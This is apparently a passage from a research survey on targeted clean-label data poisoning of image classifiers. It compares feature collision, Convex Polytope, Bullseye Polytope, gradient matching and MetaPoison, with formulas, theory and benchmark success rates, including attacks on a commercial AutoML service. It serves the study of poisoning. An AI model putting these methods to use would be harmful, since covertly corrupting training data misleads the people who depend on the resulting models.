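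$$\mathcal R_m=\mathbb E_{\sigma}\left[\sup_x \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i\,\ell(f_i(x),y)\right].$$

If some image can follow almost any pattern of signs, fooling all the substitutes is poor evidence that an image will fool the next network. For fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues prove that the complexity is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt m$, where the constant grows with the networks' depth and the size of their weights.

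Their main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$TE(\hat x)\le 4\mathcal R_m+\sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{m}\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}H_\alpha^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the largest possible loss, $\alpha$ is any number above 1, and $\gamma=\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. The Hellinger integral $H_\alpha$ measures how strongly the substitutes depend on one another. It equals 1 if they are independent and is larger otherwise.

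This bound is loose. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, so the transferability error cannot exceed 1. With 18 independent substitutes, $\alpha=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the square-root term alone is about 3.1, so the bound does not exclude any possible error. Bringing that term below 1 takes 171 networks, and bringing it down to 0.1 takes about 17,000. The theorem supports the general advice to use more substitutes, but it cannot be used to predict how well 18 will do.

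Liu and colleagues derive a faster rate, with the error shrinking as $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$. Their result holds only as $m$ goes to infinity, and it assumes that the substitutes are independent and that the attacker's image converges to the best one. They note that their 64 networks do not strictly meet the independence assumption, because all were trained on ImageNet.

Yao and colleagues allow the substitutes to be dependent, but only to a limited degree. In a simplified example, they treat some of the $m$ networks as fixed and the rest as random. Their bound still shrinks to zero if the fixed networks' share of the ensemble does too, but not if that share stays constant.

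### Theories that allow for shift

The theorem also assumes that the victim comes from the same distribution as the substitutes. For cases where their distributions differ, Yao and colleagues treat both as draws from one larger distribution, such as that of all accurate networks. This extension still assumes that the victim and substitutes share a distribution. An attacker who trains only ResNets is not sampling from the distribution of all accurate networks, even though every ResNet in the ensemble is an accurate network.

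Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) account for the shift between the substitutes' distribution and the victim's in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*. They point out that a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer differ substantially in architecture and training strategy even when they learn from the same dataset, so a bound that assumes they share a distribution can be misleading. They split the expected loss on the victim into the expected loss on the substitutes' distribution and a gap between the two distributions, then bound each part.

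A standard measure of distance between distributions would be of little use for the second part. If losses lie between 0 and $\beta$, the shift is at most $\beta$ times the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no networks. A distribution of ResNets and a distribution of transformers share none, so the bound is $\beta$, the largest possible loss. Zheng and colleagues instead define an "adversarial model discrepancy", which is meant to count only differences that matter to the attack. Under this measure, two architectures can be close if the same altered images fool both.

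An attacker who knows nothing about the victim still can't calculate this discrepancy. Zheng and colleagues instead choose substitutes with varied weaknesses and look for a flat minimum, an image whose loss stays low when its pixels change slightly. They report that both steps improved transfer and that their attack beat 23 others on CIFAR-10 and a set of larger photographs.

### What would have to change for poisons

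In all these theories the victim is a fixed network, and its loss depends only on the altered image. A poisoner's victim trains on the poisons before it sees the target image. Let $\xi$ stand for everything about the victim that the attacker cannot control, including its extractor, clean training data, random seed and training settings. If $A(P,\xi)$ is the network that results from training with poisons $P$, the expected loss becomes

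$$L(P)=\mathbb E_{\xi}\Big[\ell\big(A(P,\xi)(t),\,y_{\text{wanted}}\big)\Big],$$

which the attacker wants to minimise. The examples are now whole training set-ups instead of finished networks.

Part of the proof by Yao and colleagues would still hold if the substitutes were training set-ups instead of fixed networks. It relies on the fact that replacing one of $m$ substitutes changes the average loss by at most $\beta/m$, which is equally true of training set-ups. Their limit on the complexity would no longer apply, because they derive it from the way a fixed network's output depends on its input. Poisons affect the output through a training run, so a theory of poisons would need a limit on how flexibly they can change the output that way. Estimating the loss would also take a lot of computation, since the attacker must train a classifier for each sample.

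Feature collision on a frozen extractor avoids some of these difficulties. Its loss measures distances in a fixed network, so a bound of this kind could apply to it directly. But the bound would limit only the expected residual. Whether the target image crosses the boundary also depends on the poison's margin, which results from the victim's training. Zhu and colleagues give this as one reason poisons are harder to transfer than adversarial examples.

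The argument for diversity changes as well. If $d$ is the distance between a poison and the target image in a random network, then

$$\mathbb E[d^2]=(\mathbb E[d])^2+\operatorname{Var}(d).$$

A poisoner wants this quantity to be small, so disagreement between networks now weakens the attack. Varied substitutes can still help because they make the sample more likely to resemble the victim, but the split into vulnerability and diversity gives a poisoner no reason to prefer them.

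## Does surrounding the target transfer better than matching it?

A feature collision becomes harder with every substitute model the attacker adds, because each poison has to match the target image in all of them. Zhu and colleagues looked for a looser condition that would still change the target's label. Their Convex Polytope attack surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space, and none of them has to be close to it.

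### Why the poisons can be far away

A convex combination of several points is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The set of all convex combinations of the points is their convex hull. The hull of two points is a line segment, the hull of three is usually a triangle, and in general the hull is a convex polytope.

For poisons $p_1,\dots,p_k$ that all carry the label "ship", Zhu and colleagues prove that two statements are equivalent:

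1. Every linear classifier that labels all the poisons "ship" also labels the target image $t$ "ship".
2. The target image's features are a convex combination of the poisons' features, $\phi(t)=\sum_j c_j\,\phi(p_j)$.

To see that the second statement implies the first, take any linear ship-versus-frog score $s(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)+b$ that is positive for every poison. Because the weights add up to 1,

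$$s(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,s(p_j)>0 .$$

With more than two classes, the same calculation works for the difference between the ship score and each of the other scores.

For the other direction, suppose that the target image's features $v=\phi(t)$ lie outside the hull, and let $u$ be the hull's closest point to $v$. Consider the classifier

$$f(z)=(u-v)\cdot\Big(z-\frac{u+v}{2}\Big),$$

whose boundary crosses the line from $v$ to $u$ halfway and at a right angle. It gives the target image a negative score, $-\|u-v\|^2/2$. Every poison satisfies $(u-v)\cdot(\phi(p_j)-u)\ge 0$, since otherwise a small step from $u$ towards that poison would stay in the hull and come closer to $v$. Every poison therefore scores at least $+\|u-v\|^2/2$. This classifier labels all the poisons "ship" and the target image "frog", so the first statement is false.

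The condition is necessary only if the attack has to work against every possible classifier. A victim trains only one classifier, so an attack can succeed even when the target image is outside the hull.

### The objective and its tolerance for error

With $m$ substitutes, the attacker searches for poisons and weights that minimise

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi_i(t)-\sum_{j}c_j^{(i)}\phi_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(t)\|^2},$$

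subject to the pixel limit and the conditions on the weights. Each substitute has its own weights, so the target image can be near one poison in one network and midway between two others in another. Each step of the search finds the best weights for the current poisons, adjusts the poisons' pixels by one gradient step and clips them to the limit. Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 4,000 steps.

The residual is now the distance from the target image to the nearest point of the hull. Suppose any residual below $\rho$ guarantees success on the victim. Feature collision is then guaranteed to succeed if the target image is within $\rho$ of at least one poison, while Convex Polytope is guaranteed to succeed if it is within $\rho$ of any point in the hull. For two poisons $10\rho$ apart in a plane, the discs of radius $\rho$ around them cover an area of $2\pi\rho^2\approx 6.3\rho^2$. The region within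 $\rho$ of the segment between them covers $\pi\rho^2+20\rho^2\approx 23.1\rho^2$.

This picture makes the attack look better than it is, because real feature spaces have hundreds of dimensions and the hull of five poisons has at most four. The hull tolerates extra error only along those four dimensions. In all the others, the target image has to be as close as before. Almost any mismatch in the victim model therefore pushes the target image off the hull. The proposition's guarantee then no longer applies, and the attack depends on the image still being near the hull.

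### Results with frozen extractors

In the frog-and-ship experiments, feature collision never succeeded more than half the time on any of the eight victim models. Convex Polytope reached about 50% or more on most of them, including victims with architectures outside the ensemble. Its poison images also showed far fewer visible traces of the frog. Aghakhani and colleagues put its average advantage at 20 percentage points. A success rate based on 50 target images has a standard error of about 7 points, so the ranking of individual victims is uncertain, but an average gap of 20 points is probably real.

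Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair because feature collision had a soft penalty on pixel changes, while Convex Polytope had a hard limit. However, Zhu and colleagues say they used the same hard limit in all their experiments.

Convex Polytope did less well in the 2021 benchmark. With one substitute, it did no better than feature collision against unknown networks. With several substitutes, the two attacks did about equally well with 50 poisons, but with 250 poisons, Convex Polytope succeeded only about half as often as feature collision.

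One possible reason is that the gradient for each poison is proportional to its weight in the objective, so a poison with a weight near zero barely moves. Most of a large set of poisons could stay almost unaltered, whereas feature collision moves every one of them towards the target image. Surrounding the target image therefore seems to help most when the attacker has few poisons.

### Bullseye Polytope

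Aghakhani and colleagues found that the objective is flawed because the loss is zero wherever the target image lies inside the hull. Once the target is inside, the search doesn't move it further in. It tends to stay near the edge, where a small change of feature space can put it outside.

Suppose one feature is 0 for the target image, and −1 and 9 for two poisons. Weighting the poisons by 0.9 and 0.1 gives exactly 0, so the loss is zero. If the first poison's value rises by 1.5 in the victim, to 0.5, the target image is outside the hull. With poisons at −5 and 5, the same rise would leave the target well inside.

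Bullseye Polytope fixes all the weights at $1/k$ and minimises

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi_i(t)-\frac1k\sum_{j}\phi_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(t)\|^2}$$

within the pixel limit. The loss is now zero only when the target image is at the poisons' average position. In the example, the average is 4 for the first pair of poisons and 0 for the second, so only the second pair has zero loss.

Zhu and colleagues describe feature collision as the special case of Convex Polytope with equal weights. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that this is wrong, because feature collision pulls each poison to the target image separately. If $\bar\phi$ is the poisons' average position in one network, then

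$$\frac1k\sum_j\|\phi(p_j)-\phi(t)\|^2=\|\bar\phi-\phi(t)\|^2+\frac1k\sum_j\|\phi(p_j)-\bar\phi\|^2 .$$

Feature collision minimises both terms on the right. Bullseye Polytope minimises only the first and leaves the poisons free to spread out.

#### Is it the centre that matters?

Fixing the weights might help only because it makes the search easier. To test this, Aghakhani and colleagues ran the attack with nine other sets of fixed weights, from very uneven to nearly equal. More even weights generally gave higher success, especially on black-box victims. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is 2.32 bits for five equal weights. Convex Polytope's own weights averaged about 1.70 bits, equivalent to just over three poisons sharing the weight equally.

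This is good evidence for equal weights, but distance from the edge may not be the reason, since the target image will rarely be exactly inside the hull in the victim. Averaging could explain the result too. If each poison misses its intended position in the victim by an independent error of typical size $e$, the weighted average misses by

$$e\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j c_j^2}.$$

Five equal weights reduce the error to $0.45e$. One weight of 0.6 and four of 0.1, which have an entropy of 1.77 bits, reduce it only to $0.63e$. Errors that all the poisons share do not cancel, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

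Aghakhani and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for using only the average. Training shuffles its data, so the trained network should not depend on the order of the poisons. By a known theorem, functions that ignore order can be computed from an average of some features of their inputs. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be the features the network computes. This is a serious gap because tightly clustered and widely spread poisons can have the same average in feature space but produce different classifiers.

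#### Gains in success and speed

When the victim's extractor was frozen, Bullseye Polytope beat Convex Polytope by 7.4 points when it used three dropout versions per step and by 8.4 when it used five. These margins are averaged over the whole search, so they also reflect Bullseye Polytope's faster early progress. After 800 steps without the extra dropout versions, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 42.5% of the time with five poisons and 57.8% with ten, compared with 37.3% and 51.3% for Convex Polytope.

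The gain in speed was much larger, because Bullseye Polytope does not have to search for the weights. This gain grew with the number of poisons. With ten poisons, 800 steps took 7 minutes instead of 603.

The attacker can also average over several images of the target. In a test on car photographs, Aghakhani and colleagues centred the poisons on the average features of five views of the same car. The success rate on views the attacker had not used rose by over 16 percentage points, to about 50%, without any extra poisons.

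#### Why the attack still fails

Aghakhani and colleagues found that attacks failed mainly because the victim's training set contained ordinary frogs close to the target image in the victim's feature space. These frogs kept the target image, and often a few of the poisons, on the frog side of the decision boundary. With five poisons, victims labelled only 84% of the poisons "ship" even after training on them. The proposition assumes that the victim labels every poison "ship", so it gives no guarantee in these cases, even if the target image is inside the hull.

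Success rose from 28% with three poisons to 58% with ten. The loss on the substitutes hardly changed, so the extra poisons did not surround the target image any better. They probably helped by outnumbering the nearby frogs. Success also rose with the limit on pixel changes, from 4.5% at about 2.5 brightness steps to 33% at 8 and 40% at 13, but then stayed between 40% and 43% up to a limit of 76.

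### When substitutes and victim share no training images

The results so far come from substitutes trained on the victim's own pre-training images, which an attacker would rarely have. Zhu and colleagues also tested Convex Polytope with 12 substitutes that shared half or none of their training images with the victims. Even with no overlap, some poisons transferred, and they worked better on large networks such as DenseNet121 than on smaller ones such as MobileNetV2. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit their training data more, which would make them more likely to fit the poisons as labelled.

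Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the test with both attacks. They trained the victims and the substitutes on 2,400 images per class, with either half or none of the images in common. With half in common, Bullseye Polytope's success rate was 6 to 9 points higher than Convex Polytope's, depending on the number of dropout versions. With none in common, both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time, and Bullseye Polytope was hardly better.

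Both conditions used the same number of training images, so training set size cannot explain why the advantage disappeared. One possible explanation is that training on different images shifts all the poisons in a similar way relative to the target image. Equal weights would not cancel this shared error.

A success rate of 20–25% is still far above chance, and Aghakhani and colleagues note that this setting is stricter than most research assumes. But the two sets of images came from the same dataset and showed the same ten classes, so substitutes trained on a different dataset could well do worse.

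### Why the benchmark's rates are lower

Bullseye Polytope succeeded over 40% of the time in the paper that introduced it, but 8.5% of the time on unknown networks in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. The two set-ups differ in several ways, and Aghakhani and colleagues measured the effect of two of these differences.

| | Polytope papers | 2021 benchmark | Effect on Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 18 | 1 | Not measured separately |
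| Pixel limit | 25.5 steps | 8 steps | Success falls from 42.5% to 33% |
| Classes | Frog to ship | Random pairs | Success falls from 47% to 41% |
| Data used to train the extractors | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Not measured separately |
| Victim's optimiser | Adam | SGD | Not measured separately |

The figure for random classes comes from all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five target images each. Success varied widely between pairs. Attempts to get an image labelled "truck" worked 58% of the time, while attempts to get one labelled "airplane" worked 16% of the time.

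If the two measured effects multiply, a stricter pixel limit and random classes would together leave a success rate of just under 30%. The rest of the gap must come from the other differences, and the single substitute is probably the most important. Aghakhani and colleagues took the benchmark's published poisons and tested them on more networks:

| Victim | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
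|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own ResNet-18 | 22% | 33% | 85% |
| A ResNet-18 with other weights | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| ResNet-34 | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| VGG11 | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 7% | 7% | 7% |

Bullseye Polytope lost almost nine tenths of its success when only the network's weights changed, and changing the architecture reduced it only slightly more. Poisons made on one network therefore seem to depend on its particular weights. Surrounding the target image does not prevent this, although the attack has a very large advantage on the known network.

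Overlapping training data is a weaker explanation for the gap. The benchmark's substitute and victims also learned their features from the same images, so this overlap helped the attacks in both sets of results. Schwarzschild and colleagues criticise earlier tests for a different overlap, between the images used to train the extractor and those used to train the final classifier. Zhu and colleagues kept these two sets of images separate, though both came from CIFAR-10. Using an extractor trained on CIFAR-100 doesn't necessarily protect the victim, since Convex Polytope did better when Schwarzschild and colleagues made only that change.

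### Later findings

Later surveys explain the improvement differently. Cinà and colleagues emphasise using several substitutes, which fits the results above. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* credits placing poisons around the target image and repeats the figure of 50% black-box success with 1% of the data poisoned. That figure comes from tests with 18 substitutes trained on the victim's own pre-training images.

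In *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Guo and Liu argue that existing attacks make unrealistic assumptions about what the attacker knows, and they propose an alternative called BlackCard. According to Cinà and colleagues, BlackCard extends feature collision and still assumes that the victim's feature extractor stays fixed.

Newer measurements mostly concern networks the attacker knows, where surrounding the target image works much better than matching it. Xu and colleagues tested both approaches on a frozen ResNet-18, using target images that clean networks ended up classifying correctly. On the images that networks had classified most reliably during training, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 50% of the time and feature collision 1%. On the least reliably classified images, the rates were 95% and 28%. Xu and colleagues left out Convex Polytope because one attack took over an hour,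 compared with 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope.

Success on a known network also depends on the victim using no defence. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) reports that Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 86 of 100 white-box benchmark trials, but in only 1% when the victim used a robust training method called EPIC. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) presents a defence that also made the leading clean-label attacks ineffective. The paper concludes that researchers have studied these attacks in "adversary-friendly settings" and calls for stronger attacks.

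## What changes when the victim retrains its feature extractor?

The attacks described so far place poisons at chosen positions in a feature space and depend on the victim's feature extractor keeping them there. If the victim retrains the extractor, those positions change during training, partly because of the poisons themselves. Even a white-box attacker, who knows the initial weights, is then designing poisons for a feature space that will have changed by the end of training. Aghakhani and colleagues note that this makes the outcome unpredictable in the white-box setting too.

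Retraining the extractor also tends to work against the attacker. When the extractor is frozen, a network can fit the poison's label only by rotating the decision boundary. A network that trains all its layers can instead move the poison's features away from the frogs and leave the target image where it is. Zhu and colleagues suspect this happens because the poisons all come from one class, and such a network probably generalises well enough to tell them from the target.

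A single training step shows what a collision in the last feature layer leaves uncontrolled. Let $\ell(x)$ be the network's loss on image $x$ when the label is "ship", and let $\nabla\ell(x)$ be its gradient with respect to all the weights. A step of size $\eta$ on the poison $p$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla\ell(p)$, so the target image's loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta \ell(t)\approx-\eta\,\nabla\ell(t)\cdot\nabla\ell(p).$$

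The step helps the attacker if the two gradients point in similar directions. Their dot product is a sum over layers. A fully connected layer with input $h(x)$ contributes

$$\big(h(t)\cdot h(p)\big)\,\big(g(t)\cdot g(p)\big),$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. In the final classifier, $h$ is the feature vector, so a collision makes the contribution large. In earlier layers, the poison may still look like a ship to the network, and training those layers on it may do little for the attacker or even raise the target image's loss.

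### Fine-tuning every layer

Shafahi and colleagues got around this problem in 2018 by blending the target image into the poisons. According to Zhu and colleagues, the attack put up to 30% of the target image into each of about 40 poisons and succeeded about 60% of the time with ten classes. The 92% baseline for feature collision in the 2021 benchmark also came from end-to-end fine-tuning with a 30% watermark of this kind, on a network the attacker knew.

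Zhu and colleagues tested Convex Polytope without a watermark. They made five poisons using 12 substitute models from four architectures, and the victims retrained all their layers on 500 images. Poisons built on the last feature layer almost never worked. The success rate was zero on ResNet50, although the substitutes included that architecture, and highest on ResNet18, which they did not include. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to network capacity. Larger networks were easier to poison when their features were frozen, but when all layers are retrained, their better generalisation may help them classify the target frog correctly despite the poisons.

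They then applied the objective at several depths. If $\phi^{(i)}_{1:l}$ is the output of the first $l$ blocks of substitute $i$, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_{l=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}_{1:l}(t)-\sum_j c^{(i)}_{l,j}\,\phi^{(i)}_{1:l}(p_j)\big\|^2}{\big\|\phi^{(i)}_{1:l}(t)\big\|^2},$$

with separate weights $c$ for each depth. Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why this should help. A linear classifier on early features generalises worse, which gives the target image a better chance of straying from its own class. The shortened networks also add variety to the ensemble. The layer-by-layer formula above suggests another reason, since the poisons now resemble the target image in early layers too.

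The change raised the success rate above 60% on every victim whose architecture was in the ensemble. Transfer to GoogLeNet remained very difficult. Zhu and colleagues point out that GoogLeNet's architecture differs more from the substitutes' than the other victims' do, which makes it harder to find pixel changes that still work after training.

Bullseye Polytope's advantage over Convex Polytope is larger when the victim retrains its feature extractor than when the features are frozen. In tests by Aghakhani and colleagues with the same 12 substitutes, its average success rate over eight victims was 18 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's, or 27 points higher with three dropout versions per step. The gains were about as large on three of the four architectures outside the ensemble: MobileNetV2, ResNet18 and DenseNet121. Neither attack transferred to the fourth, GoogLeNet.

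Some of this lead may come from speed. Aghakhani and colleagues stopped both attacks after 1,500 steps, whereas Zhu and colleagues had allowed up to 4,000. Even with this limit, Convex Polytope took 1,180 minutes, compared with 98 for Bullseye Polytope with three dropout versions. The victim and substitute models were also pre-trained on the same images, so the results do not show how well these attacks work when the attacker knows neither the pre-training data nor the final features.

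### Matching gradients

When a victim trains from scratch, the attacker has no starting extractor to aim at. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, therefore aim at the training gradient. Training on the frog with the label "ship" would produce a gradient that pushes the network towards the wanted error. Gradient matching alters photographs of ships so that their combined gradient points in the same direction. The attacker minimises

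$$\mathcal B(P,\theta)=1-\frac{\nabla\ell(t)\cdot\sum_j\nabla\ell(p_j)}{\big\|\nabla\ell(t)\big\|\,\big\|\sum_j\nabla\ell(p_j)\big\|},$$

where all gradients are taken at the weights $\theta$ of a trained, clean substitute. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The objective covers every layer, and nothing in it requires the poisons to share the target image's features.

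Geiping and colleagues compare only the directions of gradients because their size varies greatly during training. When they matched size as well, the attack's success rate on a ResNet-18 fell from 91% to 61%, although matching both worked better on very narrow networks. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) argues that matching direction alone is not always best, since larger gradients move the weights further. Its attack adds the Euclidean distance between the gradients to the cosine objective.

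A standard inequality gives a condition under which a training step helps the attacker. Suppose the target image's gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance that the weights move. If the victim takes a step of size $\alpha$ along its training gradient $G$, and $\gamma$ is the angle between $G$ and $\nabla\ell(t)$, the target image's loss is certain to fall if

$$\alpha L < 2\cos\gamma\,\frac{\|\nabla\ell(t)\|}{\|G\|}.$$

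Geiping and colleagues use a condition of this kind to prove that training approaches a point where $\nabla\ell(t)$ vanishes. (The ratio of gradient sizes is inverted in their proposition but correct in the proof.) The loss can still be high at such a point, so the result does not guarantee that the attack succeeds.

The proof also assumes that the gradients stay aligned for almost all of training, which Geiping and colleagues call its strongest assumption. The attacker aligns them at one set of weights, but the victim starts from different weights and passes through many more as it trains. Gradient matching therefore has to generalise across weights even when the attacker knows the architecture. Geiping and colleagues monitored a ResNet-18 and found that the average alignment stayed positive throughout training when it trained on poisoned data, but not when it trained on clean data.

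#### The role of data augmentation

Data augmentation by the victim can make a carefully tuned poison fail. Geiping and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons made on a single ResNet-18, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness steps. Every attack succeeded when the victim did not augment its images, but only 32.5% succeeded when it did. The success rate rose to 91% when the attacker also applied random shifts, crops and flips at each step of the search and computed the pixel gradients through them. Each rate comes from ten target images, with eight victims per target, and the 32.5% has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

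Augmentation makes the poisons less dependent on exact pixel positions, much as dropout makes them less dependent on individual units. It takes far less compute than training more substitutes, but it adds no new architecture.

### Simulating the victim's training

A more direct approach is to run part of the victim's training and see what the poisons do. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, simulate two training steps on a mixture of clean images and poisons:

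$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0;P),\qquad
\theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_1;P).$$

The attacker then computes how the target image's loss at $\theta_2$ depends on the poisons' pixels, and changes the pixels to lower that loss. The method is closely related to gradient matching, because with a single small training step, the target image's loss falls by approximately the step size times the dot product of the target and training gradients.

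Poisons made on one substitute network overfitted to its weights at that stage of training and did not work on new networks. Huang and colleagues therefore use 24 substitutes, each at a different stage. After every update of the poisons, each substitute trains for another pass through the data, and any that finishes training restarts from new random weights. These restarts raised the success rate from 51% to 60%. Using more than around 24 substitutes improved success little. Simulating two training steps worked better than one and about as well as nine.

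Huang and colleagues plotted last-layer features while a network trained from scratch on MetaPoison's poisons. The target image gradually moved towards the poisons' class, but the poisons did not collide with it. MetaPoison thus uses the movement of features during training, which defeats feature collision. It also did better than feature collision when the victim fine-tuned a known network. About 25 poisons among 50,000 training images were enough for 100% success without a watermark, while feature collision failed in that test unless its poisons had one.

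### Transfer when the victim trains from scratch

In the from-scratch half of the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the attacker can poison 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with pixel changes of up to 8 steps. The attacker has a ResNet-18. The victims are a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 and a VGG11, each tested in 100 trials. The last two rows for gradient matching come from Geiping and colleagues.

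| Attack and substitutes | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, one ResNet-18 | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Convex Polytope, one ResNet-18 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope, one ResNet-18 | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Gradient matching, one ResNet-18 | 45% | 25% | 8% |
| Gradient matching, four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Gradient matching, two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

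The benchmark's main figure for gradient matching, 26%, is the average success rate over the three victims. The other attacks, including the two backdoors, average under 3%. But the 26% includes the ResNet-18, whose architecture the attacker knows. Over the two unknown architectures, gradient matching averages only 16.5%. Geiping and colleagues report 36% on MobileNetV2 for a single substitute, instead of the benchmark's 25%, which would raise that average to 22%. Each rate comes from 100 trials, so the difference could be due to chance.

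Accidental hits matter less here than in the frozen-feature tests, because networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 make fewer errors. Schwarzschild and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 93% for MobileNetV2, so it would mistake an image for a randomly chosen wrong class less than 1% of the time. Even the 8% success rate on VGG11 is probably mostly due to the attack.

The ensembles illustrate the difference between sampling error and shift. Using four ResNet-18s instead of one raised success on new ResNet-18s by 10 points but made no real difference on the other two architectures. The mixed ensemble, which included two VGG11s and two MobileNetV2s among its six networks, raised success on VGG11 to 35%. Geiping and colleagues present this as evidence that the lack of transfer is easy to overcome, but they did not test the mixed ensemble on any architecture it didn't already contain.

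#### Bullseye Polytope on TinyImageNet

On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope had the highest from-scratch success rate, 44%, followed by gradient matching at 32% and feature collision at 4%. Aghakhani and colleagues take this as a sign that their poisons can survive training from scratch on higher-resolution images. The only victim was a VGG16, the architecture the attacker had, so the test doesn't measure transfer to unknown architectures. It also had only 25 trials, and Bullseye Polytope's lead over gradient matching was three successes.

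The difference from CIFAR-10 may come from how many images the attacker could alter, rather than from image size. The attacker could alter about half of one class on TinyImageNet, compared with a tenth on CIFAR-10. The network also matters. Geiping and colleagues ran the Bullseye objective inside their own method, with the same augmentation as gradient matching. It succeeded 79% of the time on a six-layer convolutional network and 4% on a ResNet-18, although the limit on pixel changes was also twice as high for the convolutional network. Gradient matching succeeded 86% of the time on the convolutional network and 90% on the ResNet-18.

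#### Higher rates for MetaPoison

Huang and colleagues made poisons on one architecture and tested them on others, using a small convolutional network, a VGG13 and a ResNet20. Poisons from the ResNet20 succeeded over 70% of the time on the other two, about as often as on new ResNet20s. Poisons from the VGG13 did much worse on the ResNet20. Huang and colleagues suggest the cause is the VGG13's lack of batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs during training and may keep poisons from overfitting to one network.

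The attacker did not know these victims' architectures, so the 70% is strong evidence that poisons can transfer. But the conditions were easier than the benchmark's. The victims did not augment their images by default, the attacker could shift colours as well as change pixels by 8 steps, and every attack tried to get a bird classified as a dog. When Geiping and colleagues ran MetaPoison against victims that augmented their images, it succeeded 42.5% of the time on a ResNet-18, even though the attacker knew the architecture.

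Both teams also attacked Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on uploaded images without revealing its architecture or training settings. With 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded over 15% of the time across 20 trained models. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of ImageNet for one target image, with a pixel limit of 32, and trained five models. The attacker's chosen label ranked first in one model and in the top five in all of them. When the attacker knew the architecture, gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time on an ImageNet ResNet-18, with half as many poisons and a pixel limit of 8.

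### Do gradients agree across networks better than features do?

Gradients from two architectures have different numbers of entries, so they cannot be compared directly. For the attack to transfer, if the poisons' gradient points the same way as the target image's gradient in the substitute, it must also do so in the victim. Reordering a network's units preserves this alignment, but rescaling them may not. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones divides the incoming weights' share of the dot product between the two gradients by four and multiplies the outgoing weights' share by four. The differences that make feature spaces disagree can therefore affect gradient alignment too.

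The success rates suggest that gradient alignment carries over to a network with a different random seed much better than a position in feature space does. With one ResNet-18 as the substitute, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 10% of the time against a frozen ResNet-18 with different weights, while gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time against one trained from scratch. Both attacks poisoned 1% of the training images under the same pixel limit. But gradient matching used 500 poisons instead of 25, and its poisons helped shape the victim's features, so better agreement between networks may not explain the whole difference.

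The evidence on transfer across architectures is mixed. Gradient matching does better on MobileNetV2 than Bullseye Polytope does with frozen features, but on VGG11 the two are about equal, at 8% and 9%. Geiping and colleagues describe MobileNetV2 as similar to their substitute and cite earlier work in which gradient alignment often carried over between models with different weights and even different architectures. MetaPoison's results suggest that a substitute's architecture can matter as much as how closely it resembles the victim's.

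Newer attacks do not settle the question. The influence functions that Rosser and colleagues used in 2026 also compare gradients, weighted by the curvature of the loss, and their poisons transferred only weakly between two small networks. The gradient-matching attacks by Xu and colleagues cover only architectures the attacker knew. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) constructed training images that reproduce chosen malicious gradients. Poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced a network's accuracy to chance. They describe this as a worst-case scenario, and they aimed for general damage instead of one chosen error, so the result is better evidence of how much harm a gradient can do than of how well it transfers.

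## Why do adversarial examples transfer better than poisons, and where do they fail?

An adversarial example only has to cross a decision boundary that is already in place, whereas a poison has to move the boundary itself.

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the frog photograph $t$ at test time to get the label "ship". If $s$ is the victim's ship-versus-frog score, the attack works whenever $s(t+\delta)>0$. The altered image's features can be anywhere on the ship side, even far from every training image. The attacker can also push the image well past the substitute's boundary, so that it may still cross the victim's boundary if that is further away. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes it as widely acknowledged that examples misclassified with high confidence transfer better. A feature collision can't gain a similar margin,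 because once the poison matches the frog's features in the substitute, the search can't improve the poison any further.

A feature-collision poison is also an adversarial example for the substitute, since it is a picture of a ship that a cleanly trained classifier would call a frog. To poison the victim, it usually has to be an adversarial example for that model too, and even then it may not be close enough to the target frog in feature space.

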